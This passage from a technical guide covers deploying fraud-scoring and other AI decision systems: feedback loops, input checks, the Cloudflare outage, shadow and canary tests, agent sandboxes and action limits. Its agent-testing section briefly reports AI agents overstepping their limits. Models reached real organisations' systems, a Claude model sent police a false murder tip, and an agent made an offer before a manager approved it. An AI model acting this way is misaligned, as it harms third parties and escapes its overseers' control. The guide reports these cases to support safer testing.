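Two price changes a day were enough to cause this, so a loop doesn't have to run in milliseconds. A nightly pricing job could do the same if nobody reviewed its output.

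The same arithmetic applies to the example firm if its model uses a card's recent refusals as an input. A wrong refusal makes the card look more suspicious, so the model is more likely to refuse the next attempt. Suppose half of refused shoppers try the same card again, and the model refuses 80% of those attempts. Each wrong refusal then causes an average of 0.4 more, and the series 1 + 0.4 + 0.16 + ... adds up to about 1.7 refusals for every original mistake.

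If the shops' software instead resubmitted every refused payment twice, each refusal would cause 1.6 more. Without a limit on retries, the tenth round would contain about 110 refusals for every original one. The firm could break this loop by setting such a limit or by leaving the refusal count out of the model.

### Where outages begin

Many outages in AI systems begin outside the model. Papasian and Underwood (2020), in *How ML Breaks*, examined more than a decade of outages in one of Google's largest machine-learning pipelines and found that most were not specific to machine learning. Another Google engineer, McGlohon (2021), reported in *Demystifying ML in Production* that 30% of the outages in that research were inherent to machine learning and 40% to distributed systems, which spread their work over many computers. Common causes included poorly checked releases, overload and unexpected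 interactions between systems.

*Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (Ranganathan, Zhang and Wu, 2025), a newer study from Microsoft, found a similar pattern in services that run large language models. It classified 156 serious incidents from April to June 2025. About 60% began in the software that runs the models, mostly with timeouts or exhausted resources. 20% began in the underlying infrastructure, 16% in the models' configuration and 4% in operations such as releases and alerts. Automatic monitoring detected 74% of the incidents before customers reported them.

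These studies are a good reason to check servers, settings and data early, but they are weaker evidence that models themselves rarely cause harm. The Microsoft study counted service failures, so it would miss a model that approves a fraudulent payment while still returning a valid answer on time. *ML Outage Fable* (Underwood, 2021) notes that model quality is hard to monitor and that the public is often the first to notice a problem.

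### How to trace an error

When the SEC announced the Knight case, SEC official Daniel Hawke said brokers should ask what would happen if each component malfunctioned, and what would limit the harm. A firm can answer these questions with the following steps, shown here for an error in which the payment company's running count of recent payments gets stuck at zero.

1. Draw the path from the event to its final effect. Include every data source, program, model, threshold and action, and name the person responsible for each. Include old code that could still run.

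2. Choose one component and assume that it fails in a way that looks normal. A missing count is easy to detect. A count of zero is harder, because many cards really have made no payments in the past hour.

3. Estimate the cost of repetition. Suppose the zero count reduces the share of fraud the model catches from 50% to 20%. The firm then loses an extra $1.80 a second, or $6,480 an hour. Write down which measurement would reveal the fault and what would stop it.

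4. List everything else that uses the component, including fallbacks, monitoring screens and checks. Here, the rule that holds suspicious payouts might read the same count.

5. Follow the output into the next system until it reaches a customer, a payment or someone who can reject it. A thief could run stolen cards through a fake shop, and the payout system would treat the charges as genuine sales and send the thief the money. Put a check at the first handoff where someone can still compare the output with its source.

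6. Look for decisions that change later inputs, and estimate how many new errors each error causes. If fraudsters notice that stolen cards are working and the hourly loss doubles each hour, four hours cost $97,200 instead of $25,920.

7. Plan how to stop the fault and return to a safe version. Make sure that restoring an old model also restores the data definitions and settings it needs.

Repeat this for each component, and start the repairs with the largest exposure.

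After a real failure, an investigator can work backwards from the earliest wrong decision in the log, comparing the inputs and output at each step with those of a similar decision that was correct. If the inputs were already wrong, the investigator moves to the step before. The likely source is a step that received correct inputs and produced a wrong output. Yu and colleagues tested a version of this idea by disabling one agent in a team. A method that separated inherited changes from local ones found the faulty agent 77% of the time, compared with 43% for a method that used only each agent's own changes.

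The next step is to list everything that changed shortly before the first wrong decision. McGlohon divides such changes into programs, configuration and data, and a firm should check all three even if nobody released new code that day. It should also compare machines that are supposed to be identical. Before Knight's engineers removed the new code from seven servers, comparing the orders entering and leaving each server would have shown that those seven were working and one other was not.

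## Checking the data that reaches the live model

A live model scores whatever values it receives, and an engineer who finds a fault in them cannot simply correct the data and rerun the calculation, as they could with a nightly job. *Introduction to streaming for data scientists* explains that rerunning a query on the same table gives the same answer, but rerunning it on a stream of arriving events will probably give a different one. *Data Validation for Machine Learning* (Zinkevich, Polyzotis and colleagues, 2019) warns that errors in the input data can cancel any gain from a faster or more accurate model.

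### How live inputs go wrong

Training-serving skew can arise when the training and live programs fill in missing values differently. A new card, for example, has no average spending. If the training program fills the gap with $60, the average for all cards, and the live program fills it with zero, a $60 payment looks ordinary in training but unusually large at the checkout.

Live programs also take shortcuts that a nightly job does not need. *Railgun* (Gomes, Oliveirinha and colleagues, 2021) describes a rule that blocks a card's fifth payment within five minutes. To save memory, many systems count payments in fixed five-minute windows that start every minute. Suppose a thief pays at 12:00:50, 12:02, 12:03, 12:04 and 12:05:40. All five payments fall within five minutes, but the window from 12:00 to 12:05 contains only the first four, and the window from 12:01 to 12:06 contains only the last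 four. The rule therefore doesn't block the fifth payment. Fraudsters can learn the timing of the windows and exploit such misses. Starting a window every second would make them rarer, but the system would have to maintain 300 overlapping windows instead of five.

Events can arrive late, out of order or twice. If a shop loses its connection for half a minute, its payments reach the program that counts them after newer ones from other shops. The program will miscount unless it waits for late payments, which delays its answer. If the shop gets no reply and resends a message, the program can count the same payment twice. The usual protection is to give every payment a unique number and ignore repeats.

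Values can also be stale. On 17 March 2022, the American credit bureau Equifax changed the code on a server that calculates credit scores, and some features began to use a fixed date instead of the current one. More than 600,000 people received scores at least 10 points too low, and 139,000 scores fell by 25 points or more, according to an order from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (2025). An industry source in National Mortgage Professional's *Equifax Credit Scores Glitch Still Being Analyzed* said one affected feature was the number of credit inquiries within a month.

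The fault ended on 8 April according to the order, and on 6 April according to Equifax (2022). Equifax also said that the information in people's credit reports was unaffected. The error was in the values calculated from that information, so a check on the stored records would not have found it.

In the same month, another Equifax coding error duplicated disputed debts in 46,400 people's files. Equifax corrected the code on 12 April, but stopping a data fault does not repair the records it has already changed, and the company was still removing the copies in November.

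Training data can contain facts that nobody knew at the time of the decision. Suppose the example firm trains a model in June on payments from March, and one feature is each merchant's fraud rate. A new fake shop had no reported fraud in March, but by June many of its payments have been reported. A program that looks up the rate in June therefore gives the model information about which March payments were fraudulent. The model does very well in testing and much worse at the checkout, where new fake shops still have a rate of zero. *Versioned Late Materialization for Ultra-Long Sequence Training in Recommendation Systems at Scale* (2026) calls this "future leakage" and describes it as the most harmful form of skew.

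### A count that lags ten minutes

Recent activity is a standard input for fraud models. The card-fraud model in *Decomposing Global AUC into Cluster-Level Contributions for Localized Model Diagnostics* (2025), for example, uses 14 live features, including measures of how quickly payments follow one another.

Suppose the example firm's "payments in the last hour" feature falls ten minutes behind. For simplicity, assume that the odds of fraud are 1 to 500 for a card with no payments in the last hour, and that each payment in that hour doubles the odds. The firm refuses a payment when the probability of fraud exceeds 1 in 13 (7.7%), the break-even point calculated earlier.

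Suppose a thief starts using a stolen card at noon and makes one payment a minute. If the model's count of payments on the card runs ten minutes late, it will include none of the thief's payments until after 12:10.

| Time | True count | Correct score | Count received | Score given | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12:00 | 0 | 0.2% | 0 | 0.2% | Approved |
| 12:03 | 3 | 1.6% | 0 | 0.2% | Approved |
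| 12:06 | 6 | 11.3% | 0 | 0.2% | Approved in error |
| 12:15 | 15 | 98.5% | 5 | 6.0% | Approved in error |
| 12:16 | 16 | 99.2% | 6 | 11.3% | Refused |

The firm would refuse the seventh payment, at 12:06, if its count were current. Because the count is late, the firm approves ten more payments, worth $600 on this card alone.

The lag can also hurt genuine customers. At noon, the late feature covers 10:50 to 11:50 instead of 11:00 to 12:00. A shopper who made six payments just before 11:00 and none since should have a count of zero, but the model receives a count of six and the firm refuses the next payment.

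This fault is hard to see in the firm's totals. Most cards have had no payments in the past 70 minutes, so their counts are still correct and the refusal rate barely moves.

### The checks in order

The first check compares each input with a schema, which specifies the input's name, its type, whether it can be missing and which categories it can contain. At the example firm, a payment with no currency, or with text where the amount should be, fails this check before it reaches the model. TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning software, includes a tool that drafts a schema from existing data, but its guide tells users to review the draft. The draft may treat faults already in that data as normal.

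The firm next checks that each value is within a plausible range. A purchase amount cannot be minus $60, and a count of 4,000 payments on one card in an hour probably means the counter is broken. Limits on single values would miss a counter stuck at zero, so the firm also has to check many values together. If 70% of payments normally have a count of zero, a minute in which all 3,000 payments have a count of zero is clear evidence of a fault. A nightly job could run that check on the whole table before releasing anything, but by the time a live system detects the fault, it has already made up to 3,000 decisions with the bad count.

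A freshness check compares the current time with the time up to which a value is complete, so the firm has to store that time beside each value. Rajula (2026), in *Feature Freshness Budgets for Real-Time ML Inference Under Stream Lag*, shows how to calculate the greatest age to expect:

greatest age = delay before events reach the counter + time between updates + delay in reading the value

The count is between 20 and 80 seconds old if events take 20 seconds to arrive, the counter updates every 60 seconds, and reading it takes almost no time. A 90-second age limit would catch the ten-minute lag without rejecting healthy values, but a 15-second limit would reject every value, because even a newly updated count is 20 seconds old.

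Rajula tested what happens when a limit is too strict, using five features and replacing any rejected value with the last acceptable one. In a simulation, a limit just below the youngest possible age made 92% of decisions wrong, while a slightly looser one made 0.4% wrong. In a test on real data-processing software, loosening the limit also reduced errors, from 35% to zero. The activity was artificial and the decisions came from a fixed rule, so the percentages would differ for a trained fraud model. The formula still applies to any feature that updates on a schedule.

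The same study found several freshness problems. A limit that worked under light traffic failed once updates arrived faster than the computers could process them. An early version of the software updated a feature only when a new event arrived, so without new events the feature kept getting older. One feature was never too old in the simulation, which read it just after every update, but it was too old 60% of the time in the real system. A firm should therefore measure a feature's age when the live system uses it to make a decision.

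The fourth check compares the feature values the firm logged with values it recalculates later from the full record of events. This is worth doing twice for each sampled payment. The first recalculation should use only the events that had arrived when the model made its decision. If the result differs from the logged value, the live program and the training program are calculating the feature differently. The second should use every event that had happened by the time of the decision, including those that arrived afterwards. Any difference between the two recalculations is due to events arriving late.

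This requires the firm to record when each event arrived as well as when it happened. *USDB* (2026), which describes a storage system at TikTok's owner ByteDance, explains that selecting events by a range of timestamps cannot exclude one that arrived late from the middle of the sequence. For example, an event from 12:03 that arrived at 12:20 would wrongly appear in a recalculation for 12:10. ByteDance logs the most recent actions and the relevant times, combines them with older stored data and uses version records to filter out anything the live model had not seen. It built this system after its models often improved in offline training but then did worse with real users, largely because the training and live inputs did not match.

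Comparison runs as a batch job, so it can find faults only after the live system's decisions have taken effect. If it ran hourly instead of nightly, a subtle fault would affect about an hour of decisions before anyone could notice it.

The last check is to refuse bad updates. Live systems regularly load new tables, settings and lists of features, and each can affect every decision at once. Google's *A Collection of Best Practices for Production Services* recommends checking the form and meaning of an update, and watching for data that is empty, cut short or much smaller than the previous version. If an update looks implausible, the system should keep using the old version and alert a person. The old version will eventually become too stale to use, so Google also advises alerting someone well before that happens.

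### Cloudflare's outage of 18 November 2025

Cloudflare carries traffic for other companies' websites and protects them from attacks. One of its models scores how likely each request is to come from a bot, and customers can use the score to block bots. The model reads a file that lists its features. Cloudflare rebuilt this file every five minutes and sent it to every machine in its network so that the model could keep up with new kinds of bot.

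At 11:05 UTC, engineers changed the permissions on the database that produced the file, according to Cloudflare (2025). The program that built the file queried the columns of a table without specifying which database to use. Before the change, the query returned one set of columns. With the new permissions, it also returned the columns of the table's underlying copies, and the program wrote these duplicates into the file as extra features.

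The software that read the file reserved memory in advance for up to 200 features. The model was using about 60, so the limit seemed generous, but the bad file exceeded it. Doubling 60 gives only 120, so the file must have either more than doubled or already listed more features than the model used.

Cloudflare was moving its customers to a new version of its proxy, the software that passes requests on to websites. The new version could not handle a file that was too long, so it crashed and visitors saw error pages. The older version kept running but gave all traffic a bot score of zero. Customers who used the score to block bots would have turned away many genuine visitors, while other customers noticed nothing.

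The older proxy's failure would be more dangerous at a payment company. If the example firm's model gave every payment a fraud score of zero, the firm would approve them all without seeing an error message. Checking that scores vary between payments would catch this within seconds.

The text of Cloudflare's post gives 11:20 as the start of the failures, but its timeline gives 11:28, when the first errors appeared on customers' traffic. ThousandEyes (2025) measured failures from about 11:30. An automated test detected the problem at 11:31, and engineers began investigating a minute later.

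Cloudflare's engineers first suspected an attack, partly because the network kept recovering and failing again, which is unusual for an internal error. This happened because Cloudflare was updating the database in stages, and the program produced a bad file only when it ran on a part that already had the new permissions. Every five minutes, the network could receive either a good file or a bad one. Cloudflare's status page, which ran on another company's equipment, coincidentally went down at the same time, which made some engineers think someone was attacking both. There had also been a series of very large attacks in the preceding weeks.

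The engineers spent much of the first hour and a half on a storage service that was returning errors because it depended on the proxy. They tried redirecting traffic and limiting accounts. Charting the error rate against the arrival times of new feature files would probably have helped them find the cause sooner, since the network changed state only when a new file arrived.

At 13:05, they made the storage service and a login service bypass the new proxy, which reduced the harm. By 13:37, they were confident that the feature file was the cause and were working to restore an earlier version. They stopped production of new files at 14:24, tested the old one and had it running worldwide by 14:30. Most traffic then recovered, but a backlog of login attempts slowed the customers' control panel until about 15:30, and the last services recovered at 17:06.

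According to the timeline, stopping the failure took about three hours. Loading the old file took only minutes once the engineers knew which file to replace. If the proxy had rejected the bad file and kept the previous one, there would have been little to diagnose.

### Repairs and the speed of updates

On 1 May, Cloudflare (2026) reported that it had completed the repairs for this outage and for another on 5 December 2025. The December outage affected 28% of the applications behind its network for about 25 minutes. In both cases, Cloudflare had sent a change to its whole network within seconds. It already released new software in stages, but not settings and data files.

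Cloudflare now releases most configuration changes in stages through a system called Snapstone, which monitors the network and automatically reverses a change that causes trouble. This applies the idea of a canary release to data. If the proxy receives a file it cannot read, it keeps using the last good one. If there is no good file, it lets traffic through without the missing function. Cloudflare expects that the November fault would now affect only a small percentage of traffic before the system caught it.

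Some repairs dealt with the slow response to both outages, when Cloudflare's own security controls kept engineers from tools they needed. The company has since created backup access for 18 important services and practised using it with more than 200 staff in April 2026. It also wrote engineering rules, and AI reviewers check all its code against them. One rule requires every service to confirm that the systems it depends on are in the expected state before it processes anything.

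Staged updates give attackers more time. Cloudflare rebuilt its bot file every few minutes because bots change quickly. The December change was part of its response to a newly discovered weakness in React, a widely used tool for building websites. Still, Cloudflare concluded in its December 2025 plan that near-instant changes were "rarely necessary".

The example firm can compare the costs of staged and immediate release. Suppose a new kind of fraud costs it $1 a second, and an update would stop the fraud completely. Releasing the update evenly over 30 minutes leaves half of the firm's traffic unprotected on average, which costs $900. If the firm instead releases it everywhere at once and it wrongly refuses every payment, the firm loses about $250 a second at $5 per refusal, or $150,000 in ten minutes. If staging prevents nearly all of that loss, it is cheaper whenever more than about 1 update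 in 170 would fail this badly. For a fraud that cost $50 a second, staging would cost $45,000, and immediate release would be cheaper unless about 30% or more of updates failed this badly.

A firm can release updates at different speeds to different groups. Cloudflare now updates its least critical groups, such as free customers, first and more often, and its most critical groups more slowly. One of its systems started more than 50 releases in a week, and they often overlapped. Releases of a file that changes every five minutes would also have to overlap. If each release took 30 minutes, six versions would be in progress at once, and a firm would have to log which version was used for each decision to know which one to withdraw.

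## Testing a new model before it takes full traffic

A firm can release a new model in stages, as Cloudflare now does with its data files, but it can learn a good deal before the model decides any payments. Suppose the example firm has trained a new fraud model to replace the old one. It can replay past payments through the model, estimate from logged decisions how the model would have performed, and run a shadow test. It can then give the model a small share of live payments, and later all of them. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends a similar order for systems that learn by trial and error.

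The early stages of testing are safe and require few resources, but they can't replace the later ones. *Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems* (2026) cites a study titled "we have no idea how models will behave in production until production", which is based on interviews with practitioners.

### Replay on past payments

In a replay, the firm runs the new model on old payments and compares its decisions with the labels. Before the replay, it should check that the model runs at all. The ride-hailing company Uber loads each new model and makes a prediction on sample data, according to its *Continuous Integration and Deployment for Machine Learning Online Serving and Models* (2021). Several of Uber's models share the same software, so a bad one can disrupt the others.

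A replay affects no customers. It shows how many payments the model would decline, whether it fails on unusual inputs and whether it does worse in some countries or at some kinds of shop. But the firm does not yet have all the labels for payments less than 90 days old, so a replay can only test the model against older fraud.

Payments that the old model declined have no labels. In *Counterfactual Evaluation of Machine Learning Models*, an older talk about Stripe's fraud detection, Manapat describes a model retrained after its predecessor had been blocking payments for a year. The new model did much worse, both in testing and in live use. Manapat attributed the decline mainly to the missing outcomes of blocked payments, although fraudsters also adapt.

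A replay also can't show how customers would have reacted to the new model's decisions. If the new model declines a payment that the old one approved, nobody knows whether the shopper would have tried another card or left. If a ride-hailing company's new pricing model sets a price of $17 for a ride that a customer accepted at $14, its records don't show whether the customer would have paid the higher price.

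A firm can test how well its replay results predict live ones. The online retailer OTTO gave groups of shoppers recommendations that favoured different offline measures. Wilm and Normann (2025), in *Identifying Offline Metrics that Predict Online Impact*, found significant links between some of those measures and clicks, purchases and units sold. Without a test like this, a firm can't assume that the model with the best replay score will do best with customers.

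### Estimating a new policy from logged decisions

To learn about the payments it declines, the firm can approve a few of them at random. It can then estimate the results of a policy it has never used, with a method called inverse propensity weighting. Douglas, Persson and Provost (2026), in *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation*, give the formula:

average result of new policy ≈ (1/N) × Σ [π_new(aᵢ | xᵢ) ÷ π_old(aᵢ | xᵢ)] × rᵢ

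N is the number of logged decisions. For payment i, xᵢ is what the firm knew, aᵢ is the action it took and rᵢ is the result. π_old and π_new are the probabilities that the old and new policies would take that action. The weight is π_new divided by π_old, so it is large when the old policy rarely took an action that the new one would often take.

Suppose the firm is considering raising its threshold, and 1,000 payments a day fall between the old threshold and the new one. The old policy approves a random 5% of them and declines the rest, while the new policy would approve them all. On one day, 50 of them go through, and 2 of those are fraudulent.

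The 950 declined payments get a weight of zero, because the new policy would never decline them. Each approved payment gets a weight of 1 ÷ 0.05, or 20. With r as the fraud loss, the estimate is

(2 × 20 × $60) ÷ 1,000 = $2.40 per payment, or $2,400 a day

The other 48 approved payments represent 960 genuine ones. Declining those would cost $5 each, or $4,800 a day, so the new threshold seems to save $2,400 a day. But this result depends on only two frauds. If there had been four, approving everything would have cost $4,800 and declining everything $4,600, so the old threshold would have looked better. The firm needs weeks of this data before it changes the threshold.

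The method also requires the firm to record each probability when it makes the decision, and the old policy must sometimes take every action that the new one might take. An ordinary fraud model with a fixed threshold fails the second condition because it never approves a payment that scores above the threshold. *Off-Policy Evaluation for Ranking Policies under Deterministic Logging Policies* (2026) reports severe bias in existing methods when the logged decisions contain no randomness. Finally, decisions about one customer must not affect the results for another, which is doubtful when fraudsters tell each other what works.

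Randomly approving 5% of all 43,200 daily declines would cost the firm a net $3,240 a day if one in ten of those approved payments was fraudulent. The firm would let through 216 frauds worth $12,960 and avoid 1,944 wrong declines worth $9,720. Manapat recommends approving more of the payments that score just above the threshold, where the model is least certain, and perhaps one in 1,000 or 10,000 at the highest scores.

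Comparing two models on live traffic is usually more accurate than estimating their performance offline. In an A/B test, a firm gives each version to a separate random group of customers and compares the results. But Konishi, Ushiku and Saito found in *A More Accurate Algorithm Comparison through A/B Testing using Offline Evaluation Methods* (2026) that A/B tests can choose the worse algorithm more often than offline methods. The two groups in an A/B test differ by chance, while an offline comparison can use the same data for both algorithms, so some of the errors cancel out.

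### Shadow tests

A shadow test scores live payments without acting on the scores, so it reveals problems with live inputs that a replay misses, such as late counts, missing values and training-serving skew. Uber's shadow tests usually last days or weeks.

A shadow test can still be easier than real use. Uber's 2021 system could pause shadow models when it was overloaded, so a test could miss the busiest hours. Shadow models also reused feature values that the system had already fetched for the live model, so their response times might differ from those they would have when running alone.

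A shadow test never reveals the outcomes of decisions that the live model did not make. Suppose the old and new models would each decline 43,200 payments a day but agree on only 30,000 of them. Each would then decline 13,200 payments that the other would approve. The firm will eventually learn how many of the new model's extra declines were fraudulent, because the old model approved those payments. It won't learn this about the payments that only the new model would approve, because the old model declined them. Mistakes among these payments are more expensive, since a wrong approval costs $60 and a wrong decline costs $5.

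Randomly approving some declined payments can fill much of this gap. If the firm approves 5% of the 13,200 payments declined each day, about 660 go through, and the firm can give each a weight of 20 to represent the full group. Combining the two methods lets the firm estimate how much fraud the new model would catch before the model makes any decisions.

The test still can't show how shoppers would respond to the new model's refusals. If the new model uses the number of recent refusals on a card as a feature, that number will also reflect the old model's decisions throughout the test.

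### Canary releases and their sample sizes

In a 1% canary release at the example firm, the new model decides 1,800 payments an hour. The firm compares these payments with a control group of the same size that is still decided by the old model.

How long the comparison takes depends on the size of the change the firm wants to detect. For two rates p₁ and p₂, the approximate number of payments needed in each group is

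n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, so the firm would see a false difference in one out of 20 harmless releases. The 0.84 sets the power at 80%, so the firm would miss a real change of this size one time in five.

| Change to detect | Payments per group | Time at 1% of traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Declines rise from 1% to 10% | About 100 | 3 minutes |
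| Declines rise from 1% to 1.5% | About 7,700 | 4.3 hours |
| Fraud rises from 0.2% to 0.25% | About 141,000 | 78 hours, then 30 to 90 days for labels |
| Fraud rises from 0.1% to 0.125% | About 282,000 | 157 hours, then 30 to 90 days for labels |

A canary greatly limits the harm from a rise in declines. A rise to 1.5% would cause about 39 extra declines in the 4.3 hours and cost less than $200. The same rise at full traffic would cost $4,500 an hour.

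Fraud is much harder to measure. The third row starts from 0.2%, the share of all payments that are fraudulent. If the old model catches half of these, the fraud it misses is only 0.1% of payments, as in the last row. A rise of just 0.025 percentage points, to 0.125%, would mean that the new model catches 37.5% of fraud instead of 50%. At full traffic, this would cost $64,800 a day and cancel the firm's entire gain from deciding live.

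These sample sizes assume that the firm tests for a difference once, at the end. Engineers often want to look sooner, but ten evenly spaced checks at the 5% level would raise the chance of a false alarm to about 19%. *Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing* (Lindon, Sanden and Shirikian, 2022) describes this habit among Netflix engineers and presents a sequential test as the solution. The test keeps the overall false-alarm rate below a chosen limit however often someone looks, so the firm can stop a very bad release within minutes and test a doubtful one for longer.

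Lindon and colleagues also warn against comparing only averages. At Netflix, a new version could leave the average wait for a film unchanged while making a few waits very long. The example firm's decline rate could stay near 1% while the new model declined every customer of a small airline. The firm should also compare results by merchant, country and card type, although each extra comparison adds another chance of a false alarm.

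A canary test can miss rare, costly errors. If one kind of error does not occur in 7,700 payments, its true rate could still be as high as about 1 in 2,600, at 95% confidence. At full traffic, that would be nearly 1,700 errors a day.

Small canaries also miss the effects customers have on each other. If a canary handles 1% of payments, a thief can exploit a weakness in the new model on only one payment in a hundred, and may never notice the pattern. After full release, the weakness works every time and the thief can tell others. In ride-hailing, a new pricing model might draw drivers away from customers in the control group, which would make the new model look better than it is.

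The firm should assign each card to one version of the model, so that a shopper who is refused and retries the same card does not get the other version. Payments on the same card tend to be similar, so assigning by card requires somewhat more payments than the table shows.

### Full release and automatic rollback

After the canary, the firm can raise the new model's share of traffic in steps, perhaps to 5%, 25% and then 100%. Automatic rollback returns traffic to the old model if a measurement crosses a limit. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* advises full release only after the team has tested rollback and monitoring. The rollback test should include the old model's data definitions and settings.

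Full traffic can reveal overload, rare errors and changes in fraudsters' behaviour. Automatic rollback works well when the evidence arrives quickly, as it does for crashes, slow responses and a jump in declines. It can't protect the firm from a model that approves too much fraud, because fraud reports arrive weeks later. If the catch rate fell to 37.5%, the firm would lose about $1.9 million in the 30 days before the first reports.

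The firm could stay at 1% until all the labels arrived, which would limit the loss to $648 a day. But if the new model caught 62.5% of fraud with no extra declines, the delay would cost nearly $64,800 a day in missed savings. A sensible compromise is to estimate fraud early from the shadow test and random approvals, then release the model fully if the estimate is clearly favourable. Leaving 1% of traffic on the old model for the first week gives the firm enough payments to compare the two models properly when the labels arrive.

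### Evidence that staged testing prevents incidents

According to Uber's *Raising the Bar on ML Model Deployment Safety*, published in October 2025, the company's machine-learning platform supports more than 400 active uses and makes over 15 million predictions a second at peak. More than 75% of critical online uses had shadow tests, and Uber planned to reach 100% by the end of 2025. New models start with a small share of traffic, and the platform restores the previous version if errors, delays or processor use exceed set limits.

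Uber also gives each family of models a safety score. The score combines the shares of models evaluated offline in the past 30 days, releases tested in shadow, code covered by automated tests, and models with active monitoring and alerts. A high score means a team has the safeguards in place, but they may still be weak. For example, Uber's default shadow test mainly checks whether predictions change, not whether they are right.

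Uber says problems that once lasted for days are now found within hours. It does not report how many incidents occurred before and after the changes, so its account is better evidence that a large firm can adopt these tests than that the tests prevent harm.

The evidence from ordinary software is stronger. CloudKitchens, which handles food-delivery orders, used to trace well over 75% of its outages to bad releases. Dauginis and Chen report in *Deployment Confidence in Era of AI Coding* that canaries blocked more than 1,100 bad releases in the third quarter of 2025, though not all of those would have caused outages. At first, the company had many unnecessary rollbacks because a single failed check could trigger one. If ten independent checks each have a 5% false-alarm rate, about 40% of harmless releases would fail at least one. CloudKitchens now lets only its most reliable checks trigger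 a rollback, while the others alert an engineer or just record the result.

In some of CloudKitchens' outages, the canary (the new version, running on a small share of traffic) looked healthier than the old version. The canary had changed some data to a format that only it could read, so errors rose everywhere else. CloudKitchens caught such faults by also tracking whole orders from start to finish.

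Microsoft's cloud service Azure uses a program that monitors each software release as it spreads and stops the bad ones. *Gandalf* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2020) reports that in eight months the program caught 155 critical failures in the early stages of releases to the machines that run customers' software. No bad release caused a major outage on those machines in that time, and about one alarm in 13 was false. One fault appeared more than 32 hours after release, so a canary test lasting one afternoon would have missed it.

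These results may not fully apply to AI models. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback* (2026) notes that researchers have done little formal work on canary releases for models under drift. Conditions can change during the comparison, and the same drift may have corrupted the data used to train the new model.

*Governed Capability Evolution* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) tested this directly by putting simulated robots' skills through six rounds of upgrades. When every new version was installed directly, the rate of unsafe activations reached 60% by the last round. Staged testing prevented all unsafe activations but lowered task completion from 72.9% to 67.4%. The shadow stage exposed 40% of the regressions that isolated tests had missed. Rollback worked in only 79.8% of the cases where behaviour drifted after activation, which is a good reason to rehearse it.

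### Testing agents

Replay and shadow tests work poorly for agents, because each action changes what the agent sees next. Suppose a new complaints agent asks the customer for a photograph where the old one issued a refund. The old log contains no reply to that request, and an agent in a shadow test can't send the request to the customer. The firm needs a sandbox, an isolated copy of its systems with invented customers and payment tools that move no money.

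*Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends resetting the sandbox before every trial and checking what the agent actually changed. For example, the tester checks the test mail server's log to see whether the agent sent an email, and ignores the agent's own report. Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) used this approach for 507 business tasks, such as refunds and insurance claims, in *One Success Isn't Reliability*. Many failed attempts ended normally after the agent had made valid changes to the records, so a monitor that detected only crashes would have missed these failures.

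A firm also has to repeat each test, because an agent can succeed once and fail the next time. In the same study, Claude Opus 5 completed 66.5% of tasks on a single attempt and 47.5% on all 20 attempts. If every task had been equally hard, it would have completed almost none of them 20 times in a row, so the failures were concentrated in certain tasks. A firm could start by giving an agent only the tasks it completes every time. But even 20 successful runs of a task are consistent with a failure rate of up to 14%, and lowering that limit to 1% takes about 300 successful runs.

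More recent agents still have this problem. *CoworkerBench* (Barres, Mekala and colleagues, 2026) gave agents a day's work in simulated organisations. The best agent, running on Astra 6.2, solved 84% of the tasks in at least one of three runs but only 50% in all three. The researchers chose tasks that at least one earlier model had failed, so these rates are probably lower than they would be for typical office work.

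Most of the failures were not technical. On average, agents passed 92.8% of the technical checks but only 61.3% of those that required discretion or fairness. In one task, an agent offered an advertiser a new broadcast slot before the sales manager had approved it. The agent later tried to correct the offer, but the advertiser had already read it. The agent would have passed a test that only checked whether it had updated the schedule.

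The sandbox can fail. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes misconfigured tests in which its models reached the real systems of three organisations. In another case, Anthropic had a Claude model carry out example tasks on randomly chosen live web pages, and the model sent Philadelphia police a false tip about a murder. The instructions forbade logging in and making purchases but not submitting forms, according to Anthropic's report, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). A firm should block outside connections at the network level, because a list of forbidden actions can easily leave something out.

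*What Broke & Why* (2026) recommends moving an agent from the sandbox to a dry run, in which its actions have no effect, and only then to the live system. There it should have limits on what it can do and how often, and a person should confirm risky actions.

A canary test of an agent also takes longer. If a firm receives 10,000 complaints a day and sends 1% of them to a new agent, the agent handles 100 a day. Detecting a rise in wrong refunds from 1% to 2% requires about 2,300 complaints per group, which would take the agent 23 days to handle. Someone also has to check whether each refund was right.

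## Setting limits, automatic stops and fallbacks

Testing makes a bad release less likely, but a model that passed every test can still fail later, when its data or customers change. So a firm also needs limits, which are fixed rules that restrict what the system can do, regardless of the model's output.

A limit should run in a separate program from the model and use different data, so that one fault does not disable both. It must also act before the decision takes effect, which Knight Capital's $2 million account limit did not do. Knight also had no control that compared the orders leaving its router with the orders that had entered it, according to *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC*, a summary of the case by the law firm WilmerHale.

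Companies usually put a small program, often called a gate, between the model and the software that carries out its decisions. For example, when the model proposes a refund, the gate checks it against the limits and sends it to the payment software only if it is within them.

### Four kinds of limit

The simplest limit applies to one decision. The example firm might let its complaints agent refund up to $50 and its payout system send up to $100,000 without a person's approval. Such a limit catches a misplaced decimal point but not a small mistake that the system repeats.

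A rate limit caps how many actions a system can take in a given period. The complaints agent handles 10,000 complaints a day, or about 7 a minute. If it got stuck in a loop and issued 20 refunds of $50 a second, it would give away $60,000 a minute. A limit of 15 refunds a minute would not affect normal work and would cut the loss to $750 a minute.

A cumulative limit caps the total value of payouts over a period. In an earlier example, a fault sent 100 payouts of $40,000 to the wrong accounts. The $100,000 limit on single payouts would stop none of them. If the firm also allowed no more than $400,000 a day to bank accounts it had never paid before, the gate would block the rest after ten payouts. The gate has to add each payout to the total on release, because if it waited for the bank's confirmation a minute later, the system could send many more in that minute.

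The last kind of limit determines which actions the system can take. An agent that answers complaints doesn't need to change a merchant's bank details, so the firm can deny it that ability. This is the easiest limit to get right because the firm doesn't have to choose a numerical threshold.

A system can also get around a limit by splitting its actions. An agent that isn't allowed to refund $150 might issue three $50 refunds, even if no one intended to evade the rule. The gate should therefore also check the total refunded for each order and each customer.

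### How trading rules combine these limits

Share trading has some of the most detailed legal rules for limits on automated decisions. These rules are a useful model for other businesses, although most of the programs they cover are not AI.

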